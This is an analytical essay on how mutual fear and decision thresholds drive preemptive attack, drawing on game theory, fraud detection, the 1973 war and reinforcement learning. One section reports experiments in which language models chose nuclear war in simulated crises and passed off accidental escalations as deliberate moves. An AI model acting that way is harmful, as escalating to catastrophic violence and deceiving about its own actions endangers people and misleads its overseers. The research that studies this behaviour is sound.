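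At s = 0.9, the company's best cut-off falls from a score of 0.27 to −1.26, and it turns away 90 per cent of harmless newcomers instead of 39 per cent. If newcomers regard being turned away as an attack, more of them will strike first, and the company will have to recalculate its cut-off.

Overestimating the danger also does more harm here than when the base rate was fixed. Suppose s is 0.5 but everyone thinks the danger is twice as high as it is. The actual danger then rises from 3.9 to 51 per cent, and it stops there only because the believed probability of an attack cannot exceed 100 per cent.

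In this example the danger rises smoothly with s, though very steeply near the end. There would be a true tipping point if the fearful agents all had the same threshold, say 10 per cent, above which they strike. If they all expected a danger of 2 per cent, they would be correct, because they would all hold back. They would also be correct if they all expected 100 per cent, because they would all strike. A rumour that raised their estimate to 9 per cent would fade, but one that raised it to 11 per cent would lead them to carry out the attacks they fear. If they all had the company's threshold of 1 per cent, there would be no peaceful outcome, because the original 2 per cent would be enough to make them all strike.

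### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether mutual fear could increase a small initial chance of attack even when both players reason correctly. The analysis became a chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. In the later edition (Schelling, 1980), it begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

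In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, so neither player gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. But each player has some probability of attacking anyway, by mistake or out of irrationality, and both players know both probabilities.

The players' fears did not multiply. With these payoffs, each player does best to hold back as long as the other's probability of attacking anyway is below 50 per cent. If both probabilities are 20 per cent, both players choose peace and the danger stays at 20 per cent. If one player's probability is 80 per cent, the other strikes in self-defence, the first player foresees this and strikes too, and war is certain. Letting the players take turns, with many chances to attack, gave the same all-or-nothing result.

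The model includes the assumption that two players who can both see that peace is best will choose it. Without that assumption, war is possible even when both probabilities are zero. A player who expects an attack gets 0 by attacking and −0.5 by waiting, so if each player expects the other to attack, both will attack and both expectations will be correct.

Schelling then found versions in which fear does multiply. If the householder is more likely to shoot when he is more frightened, his nervousness scares the burglar, whose nervousness scares the householder further. A legislature could behave similarly if its members had different thresholds for voting to attack and the result depended on who was absent that day.

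The version closest to the earlier sections concerns two countries with imperfect warning systems. Each may mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber. A country that thinks an attack has become more likely lowers its criterion, as it should under signal detection theory. It will then have more false alarms, any of which may lead it to launch a surprise attack with its own bombers. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival lowers its criterion too.

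Even then, the danger need not grow without limit. It levels off if the product of the two countries' reactions is less than 1. Suppose that in the fixed-point example one side has an s of 1.2 and the other 0.5. The chance of attack is then about 10 per cent from the jumpy side and 7 per cent from the calm one. If both had an s of 1.2, war would be certain. One calm side can therefore be enough to stop a spiral, though a third party who wanted a war could still try to start one with a staged attack. A country can stay calm more easily if its forces can survive a first strike.

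Schelling also noticed that more danger does not always justify a lower criterion. If the rival's warning system has improved as well, a mistaken attack is less likely to catch the rival by surprise, so the mistake is worse for the attacker.

Even when the spiral settles, both countries are worse off than if both had kept a higher criterion. They could agree to raise it, but neither could check that the other had, because the criterion depends on how long an officer will wait to be sure in a future emergency, and no inspector can see that.

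### Not knowing what the other side wants

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that fear can grow between rational players even when neither is nervous or has faulty radar. In its model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows what it would have to give up to build them, in money and in everything else it cares about, but not what the other would have to give up. Almost every government would prefer that neither side built. A few would give up so little that they will build whatever the other side does.

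Suppose that the only unarmed side loses 10 units, the only armed side gains 0.08, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The 1 per cent of governments with costs below 0.08 will certainly build. Knowing this, governments with costs up to about 0.18 will build as a precaution, which raises the total to 2.2 per cent. Repeating the reasoning with this new total raises it to 3.8 per cent, and by the fifteenth step every government builds. Each government can work through all these steps without waiting for another to act.

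If enough governments have low costs, the chain continues until every government builds, no matter how rare the aggressive ones are. This requires that, for every possible cost c, the share of governments with costs of c or less is at least c divided by the loss from being the only unarmed side. If fewer governments have low costs, the chain can stop early and peace is possible.

The crucial assumption is that both sides are in the dark. If everyone knows one government's costs, the chain breaks, which is why Schelling's first model had no multiplier. (Baliga and Sjöström credit him with the multiplier argument, although that model was an attempt to produce one that failed.)

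Talking can help, even if promises are free to make and impossible to enforce. This is odd, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every government has a reason to claim to be peaceful. The solution that Baliga and Sjöström found has three groups:

- Ordinary governments, which have the highest costs, send a friendly message and mean it.
- The most aggressive governments send the same friendly message and build anyway.
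- Governments in between send a hostile message.

When both messages are friendly, ordinary governments don't build. When both are hostile, the result is also peace, because the messages reveal that neither side is among the most aggressive. When one is friendly and the other hostile, both sides build. The moderately tough governments accept this because they care most about matching what the other side does, and sending a hostile message lets them predict it. Because these governments don't send the friendly message, the chain also loses its middle links. If the most aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

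An ordinary government will occasionally trust a liar and be caught unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström compare the liars to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. The result also depends on both sides taking the messages seriously and having little to gain from arming alone. Messages also can't fix a bad warning system, so a country that honestly wants peace may still mistake a seagull for a bomber.

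Fear of attack can also make people less aggressive. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), one side's aggression encourages the other's only when conflict does little harm and moving first gives a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression does better to back off. Backing off in response to expected aggression would make s negative in the fixed-point example.

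### Weapons that frighten as well as deter

A state may attack because it would gain from beating a peaceful neighbour, or because it expects the neighbour to attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, call the first motive predatory and the second preemptive. Schelling's players have only the preemptive motive. Against a peaceful opponent, they earn 0.5 by attacking and 1 by holding back. Against an opponent who is about to attack, they earn 0 by attacking and −0.5 by holding back.

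In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, more weapons always make peace easier to keep if both sides have the same information. But they assume that the two sides know different things about their situation, so neither can be sure what the other will do. More weapons can then help or harm peace, depending on how many there already are. This is probably because weapons increase an aggressor's losses in a war but also make it more dangerous to be the side that waits. Under these conditions, inequality between the two sides can even help keep the peace, which we would not expect if only deterrence mattered.

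### How a mistaken feud can end

The models so far explain how fear starts a conflict, but not how one could end. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) consider two groups whose members interact over many generations. Each group thinks the other may consist entirely of people who always behave badly. Members sometimes mistake a good action for a bad one, and they know little about what happened before their time. A single misunderstanding can start a feud because each generation responds in kind to what it thinks it saw.

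Eventually, though, the feud provides almost no evidence that the other group is bad. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the other group is bad, and each generation has a 5 per cent chance of starting a feud by mistake. If the first generation sees a bad action, it should raise its estimate from 2 to 29 per cent. By the twentieth generation, there is a 64 per cent chance that an earlier mistake has started a feud between two decent groups. Someone who then sees a bad action, and knows nothing of the history, should put the chance that the other group is bad at only about 3 per cent. A friendly action is then worth trying, and if the other group is decent, peace returns until the next mistake.

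This cycle requires both assumptions about information. If nobody ever misread a good action, a bad one would be a reliable sign of a bad group. If people could see the full history, the twentieth generation would know when the feud began, and the evidence would not become less clear over time in the same way. The groups must also survive long enough to experiment. That is plausible in a trade dispute or a long ethnic conflict, but two countries that have exchanged nuclear weapons may not get another chance.

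### Experiments on fear and gain

Real conflicts rarely show whether the attacker was frightened or greedy. An experiment can separate the motives by making it unprofitable to attack a peaceful opponent, then comparing how often people attack opponents who can strike and opponents who can't.

An experimenter could test whether fear leads people to attack first by pairing them up and giving each a button. Pressing it would cost the presser a little money, cost the partner much more, and stop the partner from pressing. If nobody pressed, both would keep all their money. In a second version, only one of the two would have a button. Spite would be equally tempting in both versions, so if people pressed more often when their partner also had a button, fear would be the likely reason. Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how strongly people would react to the threat of a missile attack,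 because participants would risk losing only some money.

The experiments with language models are harder to interpret, because escalation alone doesn't show whether a model escalated because it expected an attack or because it was trying to win. Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites that result and a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

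Payne ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual move from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

The prompt for one scenario, about preemption, stated that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that hesitating meant annihilation, and that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Either fear or ambition could therefore explain a first strike. The scoring created the same ambiguity in every game, because the side that escalated further gained territory, even from a restrained opponent. A first strike also didn't necessarily show that a model was quick to see hostility, since the model may just have believed the prompt's statement that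 an attack was coming.

The models nevertheless reacted differently to that prompt. Playing against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, on the grounds that its chance to act first was disappearing. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by pulling its forces back to where they had been before the crisis. It reasoned that its intelligence was patchy and that acting on it could start the very war it hoped to avoid. (It later escalated, and won.)

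The predictions are better evidence of how the models judged their opponents, because they are separate from what the models did. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war, Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by 55 points on average, Claude overestimated it by only 6, and GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. Gemini's early strike fits its expectation of greater aggression, but Gemini also described its own unpredictability as a useful tool, so fear was probably not its only motive.

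GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a model that escalated for a reason other than fear of being struck first. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole increase. In a contest over mineral deposits, it used nuclear weapons on the last turn because it was behind and would otherwise have lost everything.

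Whether a spiral began seems to have depended on which models were playing. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and did no more than hint at nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities in a 16-turn game. We would expect this difference if GPT-5.2 had a low s, but the evidence is only one game for each pairing.

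The games also included accidents like the misunderstandings in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the model that made it could tell it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and the models sometimes tried to profit from them, for instance by letting an accident pass as a reckless choice. There was little sign of recovery, since no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions and opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. However, the scoring penalized restraint and most games were short, so a model had little reason to try a friendly move and little time to see whether it worked.

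Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, came closer to changing fear directly. They put 25 language-model agents in a simulated town, divided them into two groups, and kept telling some of them that the other group threatened their safety and resources. They told others that it threatened their values and traditions, or that it posed no threat. Over three simulated days, the threat to safety and resources raised the rate of hostile actions about twice as much as the threat to values did.

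This shows that telling agents they are threatened makes them more hostile, which is the reaction that s describes. But the experiment mixes fear for one's safety with competition over resources, so greed could account for part of the effect. It also was not a preemption game, since attacking a neighbour did not prevent an attack. And because the researchers told the agents how they felt, the experiment did not measure how readily they would have felt threatened on their own.

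Hostility peaked early and then declined, even though the agents kept hearing about the threat. Hostile actions in one hour only slightly increased those in the next. Agents who had friendly or neutral contact with the other group were less hostile afterwards, which fits the idea that a few good actions can end a feud. However, the researchers did not assign the contact at random, so agents who sought it out may have been less hostile to begin with.

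A cleaner test would be to have language models play the two-button game with and without a button for the opponent. If a model attacked only when its opponent could attack too, fear would be the best explanation. Researchers could then estimate s by varying the stated chance that the opponent will press.

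## Opponents who know and exploit the threshold

A judge's threshold can change how many others attack, as in the spiral of mutual fear, and also what their attacks look like. The company's cut-off of 0.27 is based on the assumption that attackers' scores follow a fixed curve. If every attacker knew the cut-off and could keep its score just below it, the software agent would catch none of them and still turn away 39 per cent of harmless newcomers. The average cost would rise from 0.60 to 2.38 units per encounter, more than the cost of admitting everyone.

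An opponent can also fake signs of an attack until the judge is exhausted or stops believing its own warnings. Attackers who look harmless move the hostile curve to the left and feints move the harmless curve to the right, so the curves overlap more and sensitivity (d′) falls.

### Gains too small to answer

In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami", as Maass (2021) recounts in *Salami Tactics*. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that children must have invented the method. A child told to stay out of the water sits with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight.

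An intruder can exploit a sensible defender's willingness to ignore small offences. A country is unlikely to go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, for example. The intruder can therefore take a small step, call it an accident if anyone objects, and otherwise treat it as a precedent for a larger step.

Suppose the company compares each customer's daily use with what that customer has paid for. Billing errors make an honest customer's excess vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The company acts only when the excess is above 3 units in a single day, which happens to an honest customer about once in 740 days. A dishonest customer who knows this can take 2.9 units every day. After 35 days, the customer has taken 101.5 units without triggering a response, more than the 100 units the company loses from a missed attack.

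The company has made two mistakes. It has counted only one day's loss as the cost of a miss. With 2.9 units at stake and a false alarm costing 1, the threshold for acting is 26 per cent, but with 100 units at stake it is 1 per cent. It has also thrown away the evidence from earlier days. (The company should still weight the later losses by the chance that they will follow.)

According to Maass, salami tactics, or taking territory in small steps, appeal more to an expanding state when retaliation would be damaging and when the state can calm its victims' fears of further grabs. A victim whose fears are calmed keeps judging each loss separately. But even a victim that foresees the whole series may give way. In a model by Fearon, one state repeatedly takes territory, and the other must accept each loss or go to war. Each loss also changes the odds of winning a later war. The result resembles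 salami tactics even though both states look ahead.

The attacker can misjudge the threshold too. Schelling suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too small for the United States to respond to.

### Keeping a running total

The company can correct the second mistake with CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", a method from factory quality control. Each day it updates a total for each customer:

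new total = old total + today's excess − allowance

If the result is below zero, the company sets it to zero, so a customer can't build up credit by behaving well before it starts to steal. The allowance stops ordinary billing errors from accumulating. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 on the total, the results are:

| Taken each day | Days to take more than 100 units | Day the total passes 5 | Units taken by then |
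|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 35 | 3 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 101 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 167 | 51 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 201 | Never | No limit |

An honest customer passes the running-total limit by bad luck about once in 930 days. If the company also keeps the single-day limit and has 1,000 honest customers, its false alarms rise from about 1.3 a day to a little over 2. Each false alarm costs 1 unit, so adding the running-total limit is worthwhile if it stops one thief about every three months at 11 units instead of 101.

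A thief who takes no more than the allowance still escapes. Halving the allowance would catch more of these thieves, but honest customers would pass the limit about every 140 days. The company could restore the old false-alarm rate by raising the limit to about 8.4, but it would then catch fast thieves slightly later. It should also keep measuring against a fixed baseline of normal use. If it updated the baseline from each customer's recent behaviour, a steady theft would come to count as normal, much as Schelling's unanswered trespass becomes a right of way.

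### Israel's alarms of 1973

Feints make real warning signs less informative. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a neighbour will attack in a given month, that its troops would certainly mass at the border first, and that they mass in only 2 per cent of peaceful months. If troops mass, the chance of attack is then 34 per cent. If the neighbour also holds large manoeuvres there twice a year, its troops mass in about one peaceful month in six, and the chance of attack when they mass is only 6 per cent. A defender who discounts the manoeuvres is reasoning correctly, and one who doesn't may call up its reserves twice a year, taking thousands of people away from their jobs each time.

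Egypt held spring and autumn manoeuvres between 1968 and 1973. In April and May 1973, amid reports that Egypt was preparing for war, Israel raised its state of alert, called up some reservists and formed a new armoured division. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely, and none came that spring. Egypt later disguised its preparations for war as an exercise, and when it and Syria attacked on 6 October, most of Israel's reserves were not yet in place.

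*Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (The Week, 2026) gives the popular version, in which Israel prepared for battle at each Egyptian exercise until it stopped taking them seriously. Historians and other writers disagree even about the alert in May.

Ben-Yishai argues in *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory* that the alert did both harm and good. It raised Zeira's standing, so Israel's leaders deferred to him in October despite their own fears. But it also led the army to train reservists and stock up on ammunition, which let units reach the front in hours instead of days. He says that Egypt and Syria intended to attack in May but postponed because Syria wanted more tanks. If so, the warning was right, but a postponed attack looks just like a false alarm to a defender, so those who doubted the warning get the credit.

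*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects most of this. It argues from minutes of government and general staff meetings that Israel's leaders did not think in May that war was imminent, and that they called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade. On this account, there was no costly false alarm to learn the wrong lesson from. The government even told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

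Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, doubts that Israel's leaders were still deceived when the attack came. From 29 September, Israeli intelligence saw activity that didn't fit an exercise, including the largest ammunition stockpiling yet reported and, soon afterwards, troops clearing minefields near the Suez Canal. Until the evening of 4 October, defence minister Moshe Dayan accepted Zeira's view that the activity was an exercise. By the next morning, almost every Israeli leader except Zeira had abandoned that view. The leaders still responded too weakly because they underestimated the Arab armies and expected Israel's regular forces to hold while the reserves assembled.

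The evidence that the exercises mattered is stronger than the evidence that the May alert did. Israel seems to have lost several days on the Egyptian front because of the exercises. The effect of the alert depends on how much Zeira's reputation swayed his superiors, which is hard to establish. Ben-Zvi's list also shows how a defender can recover some of the lost sensitivity by looking for preparations that an army would make for a war but not for an exercise.

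### Provoking a fight between others

A third party can set off a false alarm to make two others fight. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) gives the example of the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border to India's, which relieved the pressure on extremists.

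Baliga and Sjöström build on their arms-race model, in which neither leader knows the other's costs. Suppose aggression costs a leader 2 units but brings a gain of 1 if the rival is peaceful, and a leader who stays peaceful loses 5 if the rival is aggressive. This leader should stay peaceful unless the rival has more than a 25 per cent chance of being aggressive.

A provocateur who knows the costs of one of two rival leaders can make a public gesture that has no direct effect on anyone's payoffs. He does this only when that leader is a moderate who would normally hold back but would turn aggressive out of fear. The rival is very likely to react aggressively, and the moderate, expecting this, becomes aggressive too. This works even though everybody knows what the provocateur wants. The absence of a provocation also does damage, because it suggests that the leader is not one of these moderates,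 which makes the rival more wary.

Both leaders would gain by ignoring the provocation together, but they may not trust each other to do it, and a leader who ignores it alone is exposed to the other's aggression. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak. The provocateur loses his power, however, if each side backs off when it expects aggression. The model explains how provocation could work on clear-headed leaders, but the historical examples illustrate it rather than test it.

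Attackers can also pose as someone else. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites the Russian cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American officials say used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. In the paper's model, when the defender knows that one attacker has become more aggressive, it suspects the others less, so they attack more too.

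### Secrecy, chance, small steps and memory

Keeping the threshold secret prevents an opponent from deliberately staying just below it. But the opponent can probe for it with small trespasses that it is prepared to deny, and secrecy no longer helps once a fixed threshold leaks. Secrecy also prevents harmless agents from knowing what to avoid. Many copies of an AI system may share one threshold, so whatever an opponent learns from one copy applies to the rest.

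**Randomised thresholds.** Schelling suggests that a defender without reliable trip-wires might do nearly as well with "an occasional booby trap placed at random". Suppose that on one day in 100, chosen at random for each customer, the company replaces its limit of 3 units with a random one between 0 and 3. A thief then takes 300 units on average before getting caught, whatever the size of its slices. It therefore loses on average if the penalty for getting caught is worth more than 300 units.

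The random limit adds about 1.3 false alarms a day per 1,000 honest customers, slightly more than the running total does, and the running total takes only 11 days to stop a thief who steals 1 unit a day. Randomising therefore makes more sense as an addition to the running total, to catch thieves who stay within the allowance. It is also hard to defend to an honest customer who was cut off for something the company ignored the day before. If the decision were whether to fire a missile, randomising would sometimes mean firing on weak evidence to be unpredictable.

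Graduated responses let a defender answer small offences and feints without mounting a full response each time. Israel took such steps in 1973. It increased its tanks on the Golan Heights, facing Syria, from 70 to 188 in the two weeks before the war, and *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how the chief of staff put the regular army on high alert on 5 October. But early steps can feel like enough, and mild options can weaken deterrence. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender always gains from a new weapon more destructive than any it had, but a less destructive one can leave it worse off, presumably because attackers expect it to choose the milder punishment.

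A running total of suspicion works only if the judge can recognise the same agent again. An attacker may return under another name or divide the work among accomplices. If the judge pools the records of agents who merely seem connected, innocent agents may be blamed for what others did. Keeping records for a long time also preserves mistakes. The judge can limit this by letting old suspicion fade, but a patient attacker can then wait for it to fade.

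### Why a published line may still deter better

A hidden threshold may catch more attackers, but a threshold can deter them only if they know about it. The software agent misses 11 per cent of attackers at its best threshold. If publishing its rules deterred half of all attackers, the agent could miss 22 per cent of those who still tried and let in no more than before.

Schelling argues that a threat works by giving the other side a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also means that the shooter won't fire when the other side stops. An opponent who doesn't know where the threshold is can't be sure that staying back will keep them safe, so they may strike first out of fear.

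Vague thresholds also encourage opponents to test them. In the 1950s the United States announced that it might defend the island of Quemoy, off the Chinese coast, if it judged an attack there to be part of an assault on Taiwan. Schelling thought this less persuasive than keeping a garrison in West Berlin, a commitment nobody could misunderstand.

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, committing to a response in advance also improves deterrence. But when it is especially unclear who is responsible, the defender may do best to promise less retaliation than it would choose without committing.

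A judge can publish what it forbids and how it will respond without publishing how much evidence it needs. The company could tell customers that it adds up unpaid use over time and closes the accounts of those who keep taking more than they pay for, without disclosing the allowance or the limit. Honest customers would know how to avoid having their accounts closed, and thieves would know that the company counts even small thefts.

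## Training agents with large penalties for being harmed

The company can decide whether to publish its threshold because somebody there chose it. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward. The developer sets the rewards and penalties, and the agent's threshold follows from them, so nobody has to choose it. A developer who sets a very large penalty for being harmed, perhaps only to make the agent careful, may produce an agent that attacks strangers.

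### How a penalty becomes a threshold

Suppose an agent meets a stranger once, sees an evidence score, and either strikes or holds back. It loses C_FA if it strikes a harmless stranger and L if it holds back from a hostile one. Correct decisions earn 0. A simple learner keeps an estimate of the average reward for each action at each score, and after every encounter it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the reward it received. If a share p of the strangers with a given score are hostile, the estimate for striking approaches −(1 − p) × C_FA, and the estimate for holding back approaches −p × L. The learner takes the action with the higher estimate, so it strikes when p is above C_FA / (C_FA + L). But it never calculates p, so a developer can't look inside it for the estimated probability of an attack.

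If the penalty for a false alarm is 1, raising L from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 9.1 to 0.1 per cent. For the company's newcomers, the best criterion (c) falls from +1.06 to −2.01, while sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.5. As before, the agent then treats most harmless strangers as hostile, because doing so maximises its expected reward.

In longer games, the true L is often larger than the stated penalty, because an agent that dies also loses any reward it would have earned later.

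### Strangers the agent never gets to know

In this game the agent learns from every strike whether the stranger was harmless, because it loses 1 unit if so. Suppose instead that holding back from a harmless stranger earns 1 unit and striking always earns 0. The threshold is still 1/(1 + L), but the agent now learns nothing about the stranger by striking, just as the company may learn nothing more about a newcomer it has cut off.

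An agent that attacks or avoids a stranger too readily may never find out that it was wrong. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners repeat what has worked, so they give up on options that at first looked worse than they are.

A large penalty makes the agent much more likely to settle permanently on striking strangers it should leave alone. Suppose only 1 in 2,000 strangers of some type attacks, so the agent should hold back even if the penalty, L, is 1,000. The agent tracks its average reward from holding back, and strikes this type on sight once the average falls below zero. The chance that it eventually starts striking them and never learns better is about 0.5 per cent if L is 10, 5 per cent if L is 100, and 50 per cent if L is 1,000. With the largest penalty, a single attack in the first 1,000 encounters is enough.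 If the agent instead trusts a dangerous type of stranger, it can learn from the mistake, because one will eventually attack it.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if a bad first impression only reduces the number of further tries, so an agent can become too pessimistic about strangers without avoiding them completely. In one example, payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Its final estimate averages −0.14 and is below zero 59 per cent of the time. The bias in this example grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs, and a rare but huge penalty makes that spread very wide. Learners who use Bayes' rule are right on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic.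 The bias fades with enough further tries, so a long training run helps only if the agent keeps interacting with strangers.

People also tend to mistake good things for bad ones when they learn only about the things they try. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had students play a computer game in which some beans gave them energy and others took it away. The students found out what a bean did only if they ate it. Afterwards they correctly classified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones. In a second experiment, some students also saw what each rejected bean would have done, and for them the difference disappeared.

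In another of the experiments, students accepted 73 per cent of the beans when good ones added 10 points and bad ones took away 2, but 63 per cent when good ones added 2 and bad ones took away 10. Their bias against good beans was also larger with the second set of payoffs. Switching from the first set to the second is close to raising L, although it also shrinks the gains. The effect of false rumours also depended on their direction. Students who had heard that a bad type of bean was good learned the truth within a few tries, but many who had heard that a good type was bad never did.

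None of this requires human emotions. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) trained a small neural network on the same 36 beans. When it got feedback on every bean, it classified all of them correctly. When it learned only from the beans it ate, it recognised an average of 17.5 of the 18 bad beans but only 12.6 of the 18 good ones.

Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation in people, though. Even students who saw the effect of every bean tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad. An agent with full feedback on its usual partners might also be too suspicious of new ones, but the bean experiments don't test that.

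### Harm that the reward leaves out

C_FA usually covers only what the agent loses by striking a harmless stranger. Suppose L is 100, and in a mistaken strike the agent loses 1 unit and the victim loses 50. The agent learns a threshold of 1 per cent. If the reward also included the victim's loss, the threshold would be 51/151, or 34 per cent. The learned policy therefore maximises the reward but is far too aggressive for a developer who cares about the victim.

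Some training games also reward attacks. In a battle game from *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent loses 1 point for dying, while members of one team earn 80 to 100 points for killing an opponent. An agent with those rewards has good reason to attack even a stranger it knows is harmless, so its attacks don't show how readily it judges others to be hostile.

A small penalty for attacking may not be enough to prevent attacks either. In the game Survivor, from *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), an agent loses 0.1 points for attacking another agent alone, and food is worth 5 points. With 225 agents on the map, they gathered food and left one another alone. With 630, those far from the food started killing other agents. Attacking in a group earned 1 point, which may also have encouraged them. The penalty for dying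 was 1 point in both cases, so the killing started because of crowding rather than a larger penalty.

### Learning from one another's attacks

When agents train together, each one's aggression is part of the danger the others learn to respond to, so their mutual fear can escalate and permanently shape their habits.

The spiral may start by accident, because untrained agents usually act at random. In one experiment, described below, the agents began by choosing at random among eight actions, one of which was firing a beam at the other player. Each agent therefore started out with a partner that fired on about one step in eight.

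Aggression can also spread to agents whose own rewards don't encourage it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a collection of test games, includes agents whose main goal was to claim territory. They became fairly aggressive when trained alongside agents that received a special reward for extreme aggression.

Agents that learn by different methods can also provoke each other. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) reports a game in which agents clean up dirt, collect apples and can "zap" one another. In one comparison, successful zaps during training rose from 3,300 to 12,000, averaged over five runs, when an agent that could switch to uncooperative behaviour took part. Zaps also increased when a cooperative version trained with a standard learner instead of copies of itself. Yet games pairing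 the standard learner with either version produced more total reward than games between its own copies, so the number of attacks doesn't show how well a group is doing.

### What the experiments measured

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) describes the experiment that comes closest to varying L. Two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and both can fire a beam. An agent hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for the hit itself.

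After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the victim for longer. These differences appeared early and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it nearly always made them fire more. When apples were very plentiful, agents had no reason to fire and didn't learn to.

A longer removal makes being hit worse, as a larger L would, but it also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues separated these motives by matching aggressive agents against peaceful ones. They defined greed as what an agent gained by attacking a peaceful rival, and fear as what it lost by staying peaceful against an aggressive one. Both were present in most of the settings that posed a real dilemma, so the rise in firing doesn't show how much the fear of being hit contributed.

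*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis inspired by Thomas Hobbes, explicitly penalised agents for being invaded. Four agents move around a grid of 16 squares, claiming land. On its turn, an agent earns 1 point for each square it holds and 10 for invading a neighbour's land, and it loses 25 if a neighbour has invaded its own. In each of three runs of 250,000 steps, ordinary learners kept invading and only occasionally achieved a positive total score. Modified learners stopped invading altogether, but the modifications combined shared learning, a binding majority vote for peace and a bonus for voting that way, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

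Long also calculated fear and greed from 15 sets of matches. Nearly all showed some fear, but only about a third showed greed. Long links this to the penalty being more than twice the bonus, but every reported run used the same penalty. It is also hard to treat these invasions as preemption, because invading a neighbour doesn't stop it from invading back. A larger penalty would therefore give an agent little reason to strike first.

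| Game | Loss to the victim | Gain to the attacker | Why it doesn't isolate the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple gathering, 2017 | Time out of the game | Apples without competition | Longer removal raises both |
| Survivor, 2018 | 1 point and all future food | Less competition, and 1 point for a group attack | Only the number of agents changed |
| Land invasion, 2019 | 25 points | 10 points and a square | Fixed penalty, and attacking gives little protection |
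| Team battle, 2020 | 1 point | 80 to 100 points for a kill | Killing pays even without any danger |

A literature search found no experiment that varies only the penalty for being attacked and measures how often agents strike first, though one may exist. The claim that large penalties make trained agents quick to treat others as hostile is therefore an inference. The calculation for a single encounter supports it strongly. It is much less certain how far real training overshoots that calculation, because the evidence on missing feedback comes from experiments with beans, and the evidence on agents that train together comes from games in which attacking can benefit the attacker.

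### How to test for learned aggression

A small change to the apple game would make it a cleaner test. The researcher keeps the removal time fixed and deducts L points from any player removed by a hit. Raising L then makes an attack worse for the victim without making it better for the attacker. A mistaken strike should also carry a fixed penalty, and some partners should be clearly harmless.

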